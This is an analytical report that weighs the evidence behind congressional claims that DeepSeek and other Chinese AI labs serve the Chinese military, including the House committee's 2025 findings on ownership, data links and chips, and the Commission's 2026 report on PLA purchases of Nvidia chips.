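# The congressional case that DeepSeek and other Chinese AI labs serve the Chinese military

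## Who makes the case, and what "serving the military" can mean

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to the best American systems, reportedly at far lower cost. By April the House Select Committee on China (2025) had called the company a "profound threat" to US security. That committee and a second body of Congress have since argued that DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's ruling Communist Party. "Strengthen" could mean anything from a soldier using a free download to a company writing targeting software under contract, and much of the dispute is about which of these the evidence supports.

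### The two bodies

The House voted 365 to 65 in January 2023 to create the Select Committee (Harris, 2023, *GOP pick to lead House China committee vows to win*). The founding resolution, *H. Res. 11* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), let the Speaker appoint up to 16 sitting representatives, at most seven of them after consulting the minority leader. The committee has since grown to 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats. Its "sole authority" is to investigate and recommend policy, and it has no power over bills. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who first chaired it, expected it to be "an incubator or accelerator" for legislation about the Chinese Communist Party and promised to "win the new Cold War."

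The House Select Committee on China does have the power to investigate. Under its *Rules of the Select Committee*, the chair alone can issue subpoenas, and witnesses testify under oath. The minority can call at least one witness of its own at a hearing. A formal committee report needs a majority vote, and members who disagree can file dissents. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, has been chair since April 2024. The committee's future is unclear because Democrats won the House in November 2026 and some of them reportedly want to close it.

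The other body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, is older and has a lower profile. Its *Charter* dates from October 2000 and has the four party leaders in Congress each choose three commissioners for terms of about two years. The Commission can hold hearings, administer oaths and obtain information from the Pentagon, the CIA and other federal agencies, but the statute does not give it subpoena power. It must send Congress a report by December 1 each year, in classified and unclassified versions, on what trade with China means for US national security.

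The Commission's members are former officials, congressional aides, scholars and business people. Randall Schriver, the chair for 2026, was an assistant secretary of defense. The *Commission Members* page also shows that Michael Kuiken, the vice chair, sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with the Chinese labs, and that Jonathan Stivers, a commissioner, was formerly Democratic staff director of the Select Committee. These two facts are reasons not to treat agreement between the Commission and the Select Committee as fully independent confirmation, though neither discredits a finding.

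The committee's members are politicians who can compel testimony and pick their targets, while the Commission's are appointees who have a standing duty to report but no power of compulsion. The difference matters less for the question of DeepSeek and the PLA, because a House subpoena is of little use against a company in Hangzhou. Investigators have to work from Chinese public records and whatever American companies can tell them. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, began a joint inquiry into Chinese models in April 2026. They wrote first to two American firms, Airbnb and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

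The first of the two main committee documents, the April 2025 report "DeepSeek Unmasked," was bipartisan. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the senior Democrat, released it together, according to the South Asian Herald article *Congressional Report Flags China's DeepSeek AI as Major U.S. National Security Threat*. The second, the November 2026 report, came from the two Republican chairmen, Moolenaar and Garbarino. Others call the people making this case "hawks." The label describes a stance toward China that members of both parties hold, and it has no bearing on whether a given piece of evidence is good.

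Neither body can penalize a company, but both can urge the executive branch to do so. Two government lists come up repeatedly. The Pentagon keeps one, under Section 1260H of the 2021 defense act, of firms it officially designates "Chinese military companies." The Commerce Department keeps the other, the Entity List, and exporters need a license to send controlled American goods to any organization on it.

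### Military-civil fusion

The congressional argument is based on a Chinese state policy, military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*), which aims to join civilian and military research, industry and procurement so that each can draw on the other. If the policy works as intended, a civilian AI lab is already part of the military economy, and whether it has military contracts hardly matters.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai gave an early skeptical account in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They traced military-civil fusion back to Deng Xiaoping, who wanted economic growth and military modernization to support each other. Results were poor for decades. The PLA kept buying from state-owned defense conglomerates even where private firms may have had something better, in some cases apparently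 because of graft and familiarity. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy, and the leadership set up a central commission to oversee it. Kania and Laskai saw this attention as a sign of how badly the earlier reforms had stalled.

The policy reaches companies through joint laboratories, procurement platforms and investment funds. The search company Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a state defense conglomerate, where the work reportedly included AI for military command and control. Since 2015 officials have also built public procurement platforms on which private firms can bid for military work. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 dedicated investment funds created since 2015, with anticipated funding of over $68.5 billion. They warned against taking the total at face value, since some funds apparently do not spend what they raise, some may claim more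 than they have raised, and some may pass the money back to the state-owned defense industry.

American officials have often spoken as if China had already achieved military-civil fusion. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law," and Vice President Mike Pence made much the same claim. CNAS found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a constitutional amendment, but it was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds party members, and it only lists fusion among the strategies to carry out. China's legislature put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 but had not passed one by 2020.

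Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech enterprises did defense work, mainly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licenses. Kania and Laskai concluded that military-civil fusion remained "primarily aspirational."

Military-civil fusion can matter even though it is unfinished. The same two analysts, in Defense One (2021), called the concerns "legitimate" and noted that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told the Commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy, including in artificial intelligence.

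The data also stop in 2019, before DeepSeek existed, and an average over all of China's high-tech firms is a poor guide to the few labs at the frontier. CNAS itself expected the leading companies to behave differently from the rest, because their global ambitions made visible military work a liability. Those companies had reason either to avoid the PLA or to work with it discreetly, and the 2021 evidence could not be used to determine which they were doing.

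### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Even if no statute forces companies into military-civil fusion, China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, may still force them to help the state when it asks. Article 7 obliges any organization or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work according to law, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand that help.

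Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, interpreted the law broadly within weeks of its passage. Tanner argued that earlier Chinese security laws had mostly required people to prevent espionage, while this one created positive duties to assist with intelligence gathering. Officials may also question individuals and examine their files (Article 16) and commandeer communications equipment, vehicles and buildings (Article 17). The law doesn't define "intelligence" or include an explicit right to refuse, and it makes "obstruction" punishable without distinguishing it from a failure to help. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist but kept "organizations", and Tanner pointed out that officials could still approach a firm's employees as individual citizens.

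Others share this reading or go further. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US government agency, warns companies of "affirmative" legal responsibilities to give Chinese intelligence agencies access or collaborate with them. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling (2019) thought "organization" could conceivably include a Chinese parent company's foreign subsidiaries. In a 2026 statement, the House Select Committee on China said without qualification that Chinese companies are subject to the party's national security laws anywhere in the world.

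On the other side, the Beijing law scholar Gu Bin conceded the duty to support intelligence work but denied that Article 7 authorizes pre-emptive spying. A critic in The Diplomat (2019) thought this defense would lead readers to the opposite conclusion. In 2024 Jeremy Daum, who runs a project translating Chinese statutes, doubted that Article 7 was ever meant to require active participation in gathering information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, penalties apply only to obstruction, and the phrase "according to law" may bring in other statutes, including the personal data law. A draft of the later Data Security Law, for instance, required officials to follow "strict approval procedures" before consulting data held by companies. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* described this as a possible step toward limiting the intelligence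 law.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Daum accepts that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the statute means. Kania and Laskai also argued that the party-state "does not need a law" to make a company turn over technology. They questioned how often this happens and how well it works. Didi, the ride-hailing company, once answered a regulator's demand for user data with paper printouts, and Tencent and Alibaba at first refused the central bank's request for customer data. In Kania and Laskai's judgment, none of the security laws lays the groundwork for a general regime of compelled technology transfer.

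The law has a more basic limitation as evidence against DeepSeek. It applies to every organization in China, so even on the broadest reading it cannot show that an AI lab has any particular relationship with the PLA. The lab differs from an ordinary business in having user data, skilled people and the ability to build models, which the state might want.

### Five claims

"Serves the military" can mean at least five things when said of a lab, each a stronger claim than the one before. The examples below use an invented Chinese lab called Heron.

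| Claim | What it asserts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The state could compel the lab to help. | Security officials could demand Heron's user logs tomorrow. So far they have not. |
| Association | The lab shares people or funders with the military. | Heron's chief scientist took a doctorate in a university laboratory that the PLA pays for. |
| Use | Military organizations run the lab's models. | A naval institute downloads Heron's model to summarize maintenance reports. Nobody at Heron knows. |
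| Supply | The lab sells to the military or supports its use of the models. | Heron signs a contract to install the model at the institute and sends engineers to keep it running. |
| Direction | The military sets the lab's work. | A PLA office decides what Heron trains next, and Heron drops a consumer product to build a target-recognition system. |

This classification is the report's own; neither congressional body uses it. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, however much of it there is. Ten Heron researchers with doctorates from military-funded laboratories are strong evidence of association, but they don't show whether Heron has ever sold the PLA anything. A stronger claim can also be true when a weaker one is not. For example, the naval institute can run Heron's model without any personal link between the two.

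For DeepSeek, the step from use to supply matters most because of how the company distributes its models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as makers of Chinese models that are open-weight or available through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers. A developer has a way to learn who its API customers are but no way to learn who runs a downloaded model, so even a thousand PLA users of a downloaded model would not appear in its records.

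Kania and Laskai noticed a version of this problem in 2021, when Baidu, Alibaba and others were opening shared AI platforms at the government's urging. They wrote that such resources are available to military users, "as are those developed by American institutions."

How strong the claim must be depends on the decision it supports. A US agency deciding whether its staff may put DeepSeek's app on their phones can reasonably rely on exposure alone, since its concern is what could happen to the data. Calling DeepSeek a supplier of the PLA requires showing that DeepSeek did something for the military, such as making a sale, signing a support contract or adapting a model to a military customer's order.

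## Company records, teachers and data links: the April 2025 report on DeepSeek

On April 16, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP published "DeepSeek Unmasked," eleven pages of text followed by notes and an ownership chart. It has four findings:

1. DeepSeek's app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company.
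2. The chatbot covertly alters its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
3. DeepSeek very likely copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
4. DeepSeek appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the US now restricts from export to China.

None of these is a claim that DeepSeek supplies the PLA. Only the first mentions the military, in a label applied to another company. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended tighter chip controls, more money for enforcement, a ban on Chinese models in federal procurement and better planning for surprises in AI, but it did not ask the Pentagon or the Commerce Department to put DeepSeek on a list. In a 2026 report on China's access to AI technology, the committee summarized its DeepSeek investigation as having revealed copied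 capabilities and restricted chips.

Readers therefore have to infer any link between DeepSeek and the PLA from details, most of them on a single page about the company's ownership and surroundings. The censorship finding doesn't help establish a link, because every chatbot maker in China works under the same content rules.

### Ownership and money

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, was already using AI to make trading decisions, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The committee's main point about ownership is that Liang still controls both companies, although they are legally separate. It cites Chinese corporate filings that it has on file.

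Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile compiled that January, traces the same structure from open sources. It reports that a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owns 99 percent of DeepSeek and Liang owns the other 1 percent directly. Liang also holds 50.1 percent of the partnership, which brings his share of DeepSeek to about 50.6 percent. His total share is higher because nearly all the rest of Ningbo Cheng'en belongs to another partnership that he shares with colleagues, including two High-Flyer executives.

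Neither Exovera nor the committee names a state investor at any of these layers. This is decent evidence that the state owned no part of DeepSeek in early 2025. It is weaker evidence that the state gave no help, because a share register would not show a grant, a cheap loan or free computing time. Exovera warned that the affiliations of DeepSeek's founders and investors are complex and hard to establish from public information.

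The evidence on DeepSeek's funding supports the same conclusion as the evidence on its shares. The committee put High-Flyer's initial funding at $420 million, citing a July 2024 article in a Chinese business newspaper whose headline, in the committee's translation, calls the money "self-funded." *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, an article by Matthew Johnson for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives the same sum in yuan, 3 billion, but adds that industry estimates of DeepSeek's total spending on servers were closer to $1.6 billion. High-Flyer may have paid the difference too. It was managing 100 billion yuan by 2021, though assets under management mostly belong to clients. Nobody has shown that any of the money came from the military.

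DeepSeek operates in the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a state-subsidized zone that the committee described as "explicitly guided by 'Xi Jinping Thought.'" The phrase comes from a 2021 city plan for the AI industry and applies to everyone the plan covers. The committee did not identify any subsidy to DeepSeek.

Johnson collected signs of official favor more specific to the company. Liang spoke at a meeting with China's premier in January 2025. DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary was one of thirty organizations drafting a national data security standard. An affiliate of High-Flyer held the status of national "high-tech enterprise," which can bring tax breaks, funding and access to government procurement. But 13,191 companies in Zhejiang province received that status in 2023 alone. DeepSeek's relationship with local officials may not have been especially warm, either.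 It was absent when the province's party secretary met technology firms in February 2025. The consultancy Trivium China guessed in *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025) that the company had declined to come.

The committee also wrote that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have "ties to state-linked hardware distributors and the strategic Zhejiang Lab," and cited Johnson's article, which mentions neither the lab nor any distributor. Johnson does discuss online rumors that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was behind DeepSeek, but concludes that no available evidence confirms them. In a section heading, Johnson warns that looking for state connections "misses the network for the nodes."

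The material on the lab is in a different Jamestown article. Brazil (2025), in *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns*, described Zhejiang Lab as a joint venture of the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba that carries out sensitive research and funds and recruits for AI development across the province. China's science ministry called the lab the "core soul" of the Hangzhou corridor, and the lab says it aims to build "national strategic scientific and technological capabilities." The committee joined these statements into one quotation and attributed all of it to the ministry, which makes the lab sound like the center of a national program.

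Brazil thought the lab showed that DeepSeek was "deeply woven" into China's national AI ecosystem, but he identified no contract, grant or shared employee. If the lab funded DeepSeek, that would be a tie to the provincial government. Showing a tie to the PLA would still require evidence that the PLA was behind the money or the work.

### Two things called Firefly

The only support in the committee's notes for the remaining claim, about "state-linked hardware distributors," is a February 4, 2025 post on Xueqiu, a Chinese stock-discussion site. The committee translated the post's title as "DeepSeek's Computing Power Comes from Firefly, Firefly Factory Comes from CEC Galaxy."

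"CEC Galaxy" is a mistranslation of the Chinese name of CECport, a large electronics distributor listed in Shenzhen. The same note wrongly gives High-Flyer's name as "Ubiquant," a rival fund. Calling CECport state-linked is fair because China's national chip investment fund owned about 7.4 percent of it in September 2025, before selling down to just under 5 percent, according to CECport's shareholder notice of January 2026.

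The problem is with "Firefly," which is the Chinese name (*yinghuo*) of High-Flyer's supercomputer. The company calls it Fire-Flyer in English. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek paper that the committee cites in the same note, describes the second version as a cluster built in 2021 with 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors, AMD chips and Mellanox networking.

CECport's Firefly Workshop, which the post calls the "Firefly Factory", is a hardware-design service that makes small circuit boards. CECport's *CEK8902-S905D3* specification sheet (2022) describes one with four processor cores, 2 gigabytes of memory and a 5-volt supply. The sheet suggests it for advertising screens and self-service kiosks and compares it with the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists. At a trade fair in April 2025, CECport (2025) showed newer Firefly boards for industrial robots,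 cameras and drones. These boards are not supercomputer parts, and the post's title appears to connect two unrelated products because both have the Chinese word for firefly in their names.

CECport could still have sold High-Flyer some hardware. A company profile, *Shenzhen CECport Technologies Co., Ltd*, lists Nvidia and AMD among the brands CECport is authorized to distribute. The committee does not cite an invoice or a customs record, either of which would settle whether a sale took place.

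The date of the post is another reason for caution about relying on a stock forum to identify DeepSeek's suppliers. Chinese investors were then bidding up stocks with a rumored DeepSeek connection. According to Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025), twelve listed companies had publicly denied working with DeepSeek by February 21. Some of the false claims had also appeared in the DeepSeek chatbot's answers.

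### Liang's teacher

In the ownership page's most direct reference to military work, the committee wrote that Liang had been a student of Professor Xiang Zhiyu and that Xiang's research had "military applications," including drone swarms and battlefield systems. The committee took this from Brazil's article, which is worded more cautiously.

Brazil wrote that Liang "appears" to have first studied AI under Xiang at Zhejiang University. Most of Xiang's work has civilian uses, such as recognizing stop lights and detecting pedestrians. Brazil also found papers and patents on cooperating drones, on tracking ground targets from the air, and on driving through dense vegetation or without satellite navigation. He read these as military applications.

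Some of that is interpretation. The titles Brazil lists include a 2011 paper on tracking ground targets from an unmanned aircraft, which has an obvious military use. They also include two papers on detecting obstacles in vegetation, which could be as useful in farming or forestry as in the military. None of the listed titles mentions a battlefield. Brazil did not report that Xiang had worked for the PLA or that it had paid for any of this research. The only paper he identified as co-written by Liang and Xiang, also from 2011, is about keeping a moving target in view of a swiveling camera.

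Xiang's publications are weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA, because they are about equally likely whether or not it does. Even if DeepSeek had no dealings with the PLA, Liang would still have gone to a large engineering university, where a professor of machine vision could easily have published on drones, since tracking a car and tracking a tank take much the same algorithm. The same reasoning would connect many American AI companies to the Pentagon, which has funded university computer science for decades.

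The link is weaker still because Liang's paper with Xiang came out twelve years before DeepSeek existed and has little to do with language models. A PLA grant for Liang's own research, or a joint project between Xiang and DeepSeek, would be real evidence of association. The committee has shown an association with a man who did some research of military interest, but not with the military itself.

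Exovera's profile contains personnel leads that the committee did not pursue. DeepSeek had 139 research and development staff, and Exovera lists Beihang, an aerospace university with close ties to the defense industry, among the places they trained. Xu Jin, a minority shareholder in one of the High-Flyer companies, once worked at a Huawei research institute. Neither fact shows that DeepSeek does military work. But a count of how many employees came from defense-funded laboratories, with details of what they worked on there, would be more informative about the company than its founder's link to an old teacher.

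### The China Mobile code

The committee's most developed argument concerns user data. It links DeepSeek's login page to a company on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, and it is the only finding that involves an official military designation.

Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity company, deciphered a heavily obfuscated script on the login page of DeepSeek's website. Tau (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, that the script contained links to systems that China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, uses for authentication and identity management. The script also appeared to capture details about the user's device, a practice called fingerprinting that technology companies around the world use for security and advertising. The AP asked two academic security experts, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, to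 check Feroot's work. Both confirmed the links, and Reardon considered it "clear that China Mobile is somehow involved in registering for DeepSeek."

The code exists, but it is less certain whether it sends anyone's data to China Mobile. Neither Feroot nor the two academics saw this happen when they tested logins in North America. They could not rule it out for other users, and Reardon thought the code was probably active for some people or some ways of logging in. The code could be there to verify phone numbers, an ordinary service that mobile carriers provide to apps, in which case it would mainly affect customers with Chinese numbers. Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, found it "hard to believe that something like this was accidental." The researchers examined only the website, not the mobile app. DeepSeek and China Mobile did not answer the AP's emails.

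The argument then turns to China Mobile's poor standing in the US. The Federal Communications Commission refused it permission to operate in 2019, the New York Stock Exchange delisted it in 2021, and the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company. These facts are well documented, but they concern China Mobile and don't depend on anything DeepSeek has done.

The committee therefore concluded that DeepSeek's reliance on China Mobile guarantees that Americans' data will be stored on and travel over "networks controlled by the Chinese government." That conclusion is much too strong, because the committee had conceded earlier on the same page that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed." A link in a login script might pass along a phone number or a device identifier, but it does not show that China Mobile stores anyone's conversations. Nobody had observed even that limited transfer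 for an American user.

Even without the China Mobile link, the evidence supports a more modest conclusion. DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it stores user data on servers in China, where the intelligence law and related statutes apply. Brazil wrote that DeepSeek had claimed the opposite, but the policy is the better source. The committee also cited security researchers who found that the mobile app sent much of its data without proper encryption, so a third party could intercept it in transit.

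This is exposure, in the terms used earlier, because the state could obtain the data. The China Mobile code adds little to that exposure and doesn't show supply. If the code does what it seems to do, DeepSeek is using a phone company's login service, as other app makers may, which makes it a customer of a designated company. The committee's point about tracking tools from Tencent, another company on the Pentagon's list, likewise shows only that DeepSeek is a customer.

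### Copied outputs and restricted chips

The findings on distillation and chips concern what DeepSeek took from American companies, and they would matter even if it had no link to the PLA. OpenAI wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract the reasoning of its models, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. This is first-hand testimony, though it comes from a competitor and the committee has published only an extract. The conduct it describes breaks OpenAI's terms of service, and the committee went further and called it "unlawful." *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is the source of the chip estimate of 10,000 each of Nvidia's A100, H800 and H100, and 30,000 H20s. The total of 60,000 is not a count of smuggled chips, since half are H20s, which the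 committee was asking the government to add to the export controls, and High-Flyer had installed its 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls of October 2022. The H100s are the hardest to account for lawfully. DeepSeek has insisted that it used no illegally imported chips, and Singapore's trade ministry repeated Nvidia's assurance that it had no reason to believe chips sold through Singapore had reached DeepSeek. The committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports to the company, but the Reuters headline it cites describes fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. Smuggling, if it took place, would be a serious breach of export law, but it would not show what DeepSeek did with the chips or for whom.

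### How the claims grew after publication

The committee's press release was less accurate than its report. House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), released by the Republican side, quotes Moolenaar calling DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal." The report cites a test in which the chatbot altered or suppressed 85 percent of its answers on politically sensitive topics, but the release gives the figure as more than 85 percent of all its responses. The release also presents "Xi Jinping Thought" as the ideology of DeepSeek or its owner, whereas the report connects it to the Hangzhou corridor.

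The Democrats released their own version, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). It leaves out the censorship figure and the "weapon" quotation, and it says DeepSeek "likely" trained on unlawfully obtained material, which the Republican version states without qualification. But it repeats the line about ideology, and both versions misspell Liang's name.

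The biggest change came nine days after publication, when the House Select Committee on the CCP's weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), described DeepSeek as "operating with links to the Chinese military." It added that China's military research institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to generate code, write in foreign languages and develop models with possible applications in cyber warfare and surveillance. It also presented the diversion of Nvidia chips through shell companies as a finding of the report, although the report has no evidence about shell companies.

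The committee gave no source for its sentence about research institutes, the most important thing it published on DeepSeek and the PLA that month. "DeepSeek Unmasked" does not document the claim either. The committee may have had other information, and the claim is plausible, since a military institute can download DeepSeek's models like anyone else. Even taken at face value, the claim concerns only the institutes' use of DeepSeek. In the newsletter, the committee did not identify the institutes or say whether anyone at DeepSeek knew about that use. Checking the claim would take records from the military side, such as tenders, contracts and research papers that name the model.

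## Official judgments: the Commission's annual reports and US government listings

House investigators published little about the PLA itself in April 2025. The Commission, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have said more. Their judgments deserve some extra weight because officials can draw on classified material. How much extra weight depends on what officials must establish before making a judgment, and some listings require them to establish little.

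### How the Commission writes a report

The twelve commissioners hold public hearings with outside experts, assign research to staff and contractors, and receive classified briefings from federal agencies. They then negotiate a single text. In the letter that opens the *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, the Commission's leaders said the members had reached a "broad and bipartisan consensus" on the contents.

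Consensus makes it hard for one party to add a theory that only its own members favor. But the twelve commissioners' judgments aren't independent, because they all work from the same testimony, staff drafts and briefings. Outsiders can't see the briefings, though they can follow the footnotes.

The 2024 report is best known for its first recommendation, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The case for such a program assumed that China was racing toward the same goal. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected at the time that the Commission had offered little evidence of this. Even if China was racing, that would be a matter of Chinese policy and would not show whether any particular lab works for the PLA.

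In 2025 the Commission focused more on manufacturing, energy and space. It returned to AI in March 2026 with a staff paper, *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), which found that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. Developers had built more than 100,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen and shared them on Hugging Face, the main public site for AI models. Wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. Luong names Alibaba, but the finding about the company is commercial.

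### The November 2026 report

The Commission released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on November 18, 2026. Two of the report's ten chapters bear on AI labs. Chapter 7 is titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize: How China Is Turning Data into Assets and Ammunition." Chapter 8 is the first part of a study of the AI supply chain "from Wafer to Weights," meaning from the silicon in a chip to the finished model.

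The Commission's proposed remedies for data are based on jurisdiction, although the word "ammunition" suggests a military finding. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the 30 recommendations, the Commission wants data brokers to get people's consent before selling or sharing their personal information. It would also ban brokers from sending sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with consent. That ban would cover a Chinese lab even if it had no contact with the military, which applies the exposure argument to a whole country.

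The Commission wrote that China is trying to evade US export controls to get the advanced chips behind its "intelligentization drive." AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that the PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" to mean building AI into weapons, command and control, logistics and "kill chains," the steps from finding a target to striking it.

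The Commission found that Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan series, still trail those of Nvidia and its American rival AMD. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission also saw China as behind in high-end chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software, where Nvidia's CUDA is the system most AI developers write for. The commissioners called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to US export controls. They also found that Chinese firms were using Nvidia chips remotely in data centers in places such as Malaysia.

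Most of these findings concern Chinese policy or Chinese industry as a whole. Huawei and Cambricon are named, but as makers of chips that fall short. None of these findings is that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot sold a model to the PLA.

The recommendation on Chinese open-weight models doesn't depend on such a finding either. Radio Free Asia reported that the Commission saw data and cybersecurity risks in American use of the models. The Commission proposed independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for uses involving critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data, along with better disclosure of where a model came from. These measures are much narrower than a ban. According to AsiaOne, the Trump administration was considering a lighter measure that week, which would require US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

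Nvidia had argued against broad restrictions months earlier. According to *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called open Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi "excellent" and wanted Americans to embrace them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter hosted by Nvidia, argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem. Neither Huang's remarks nor the letter answers the concern about military use. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run them need chips.

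### What military buyers wanted Nvidia chips for

Chinese procurement records are the best public evidence that the PLA wants American chips. PLA-linked units repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 between 2019 and 2025 for purposes including cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development, according to 吳 (2026), *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk about the Commission's report. The date range must be approximate, because Nvidia launched the A100, the oldest of the four, in 2020.

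Reuters has published more detail about one buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defense," a group of universities with a history of defense research. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2001 over alleged involvement in missile proliferation and military research. Its management school nonetheless bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan in October 2026, according to procurement records cited in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The seller was a little-known company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology.

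The university also rented chips. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for servers with eight H200s, to fine-tune AI models and train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of one H200. Other contracts covered eight A100s and eight A800s, and in April another institute rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

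The university's reported purchases and rentals come to about 60 chips, while DeepSeek's parent had installed 10,000 A100s by 2021. Sixty chips are useful for running simulations or adapting an existing model, but they are too few to train a frontier model.

Reuters reviewed 26 records from 2026 and found several buyers or renters besides the university with close links to the defense industry or military research. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports another case. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that, over a longer period, at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners won bids to supply organizations on the Entity List for military ties. The customers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three large defense contractors and a unit of the PLA.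 Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records did not show that every deal included them.

These records are good evidence that military institutions want American computing power and can get some of it, but almost no evidence that AI labs supply the military. The sellers are hardware dealers and computing-rental firms. A university that simulates airflow over a wing doesn't need a language model, and one that fine-tunes a language model could download an open-weight model without dealing with its developer. A defense institute would also need chips if a lab had sold it a model to run on its own servers, so the purchases are about as likely whether or not labs supply the military.

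In January 2026, the House Select Committee blurred the distinction between the PLA using a model and DeepSeek helping the PLA. In a post on X quoted by Business Report (2026), it wrote that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's products and that these "ended up supporting an AI model used by the PLA." Even if all of this is true, it would not show whether DeepSeek helped the PLA.

Nvidia replied at the time that Chinese-made chips already met all of the Chinese military's needs, "with millions to spare." The Commission's account of the computing gap conflicts with that claim. Both could be partly right, since a country can have plenty of chips for guiding missiles and still lack good ones for training large models. But the purchases count against Nvidia's claim that domestic chips met every need, because a blacklisted university had little reason to seek H200s through an obscure dealer if domestic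 chips would have done the same job as easily.

Nvidia also maintains that export controls have effectively shut it out of China's market for AI data-center chips, which is hard to reconcile with its own sales. Stan reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in China in the third quarter of 2026 before halting shipments. AsiaOne cited a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. The US government had begun allowing some H200 exports case by case in January, but the change did not lift the separate restrictions on organizations on the Entity List.

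### Is the Commission a neutral fact-finder?

Critics see the Commission as a participant in China policy. Beijing has long accused it of ideological bias. A more substantive complaint is that Congress asked it to recommend legislation as well as gather facts, so the same people weigh the evidence and decide what to recommend. Some commissioners also have outside interests. The vice chair, for example, sits on an Anthropic advisory council.

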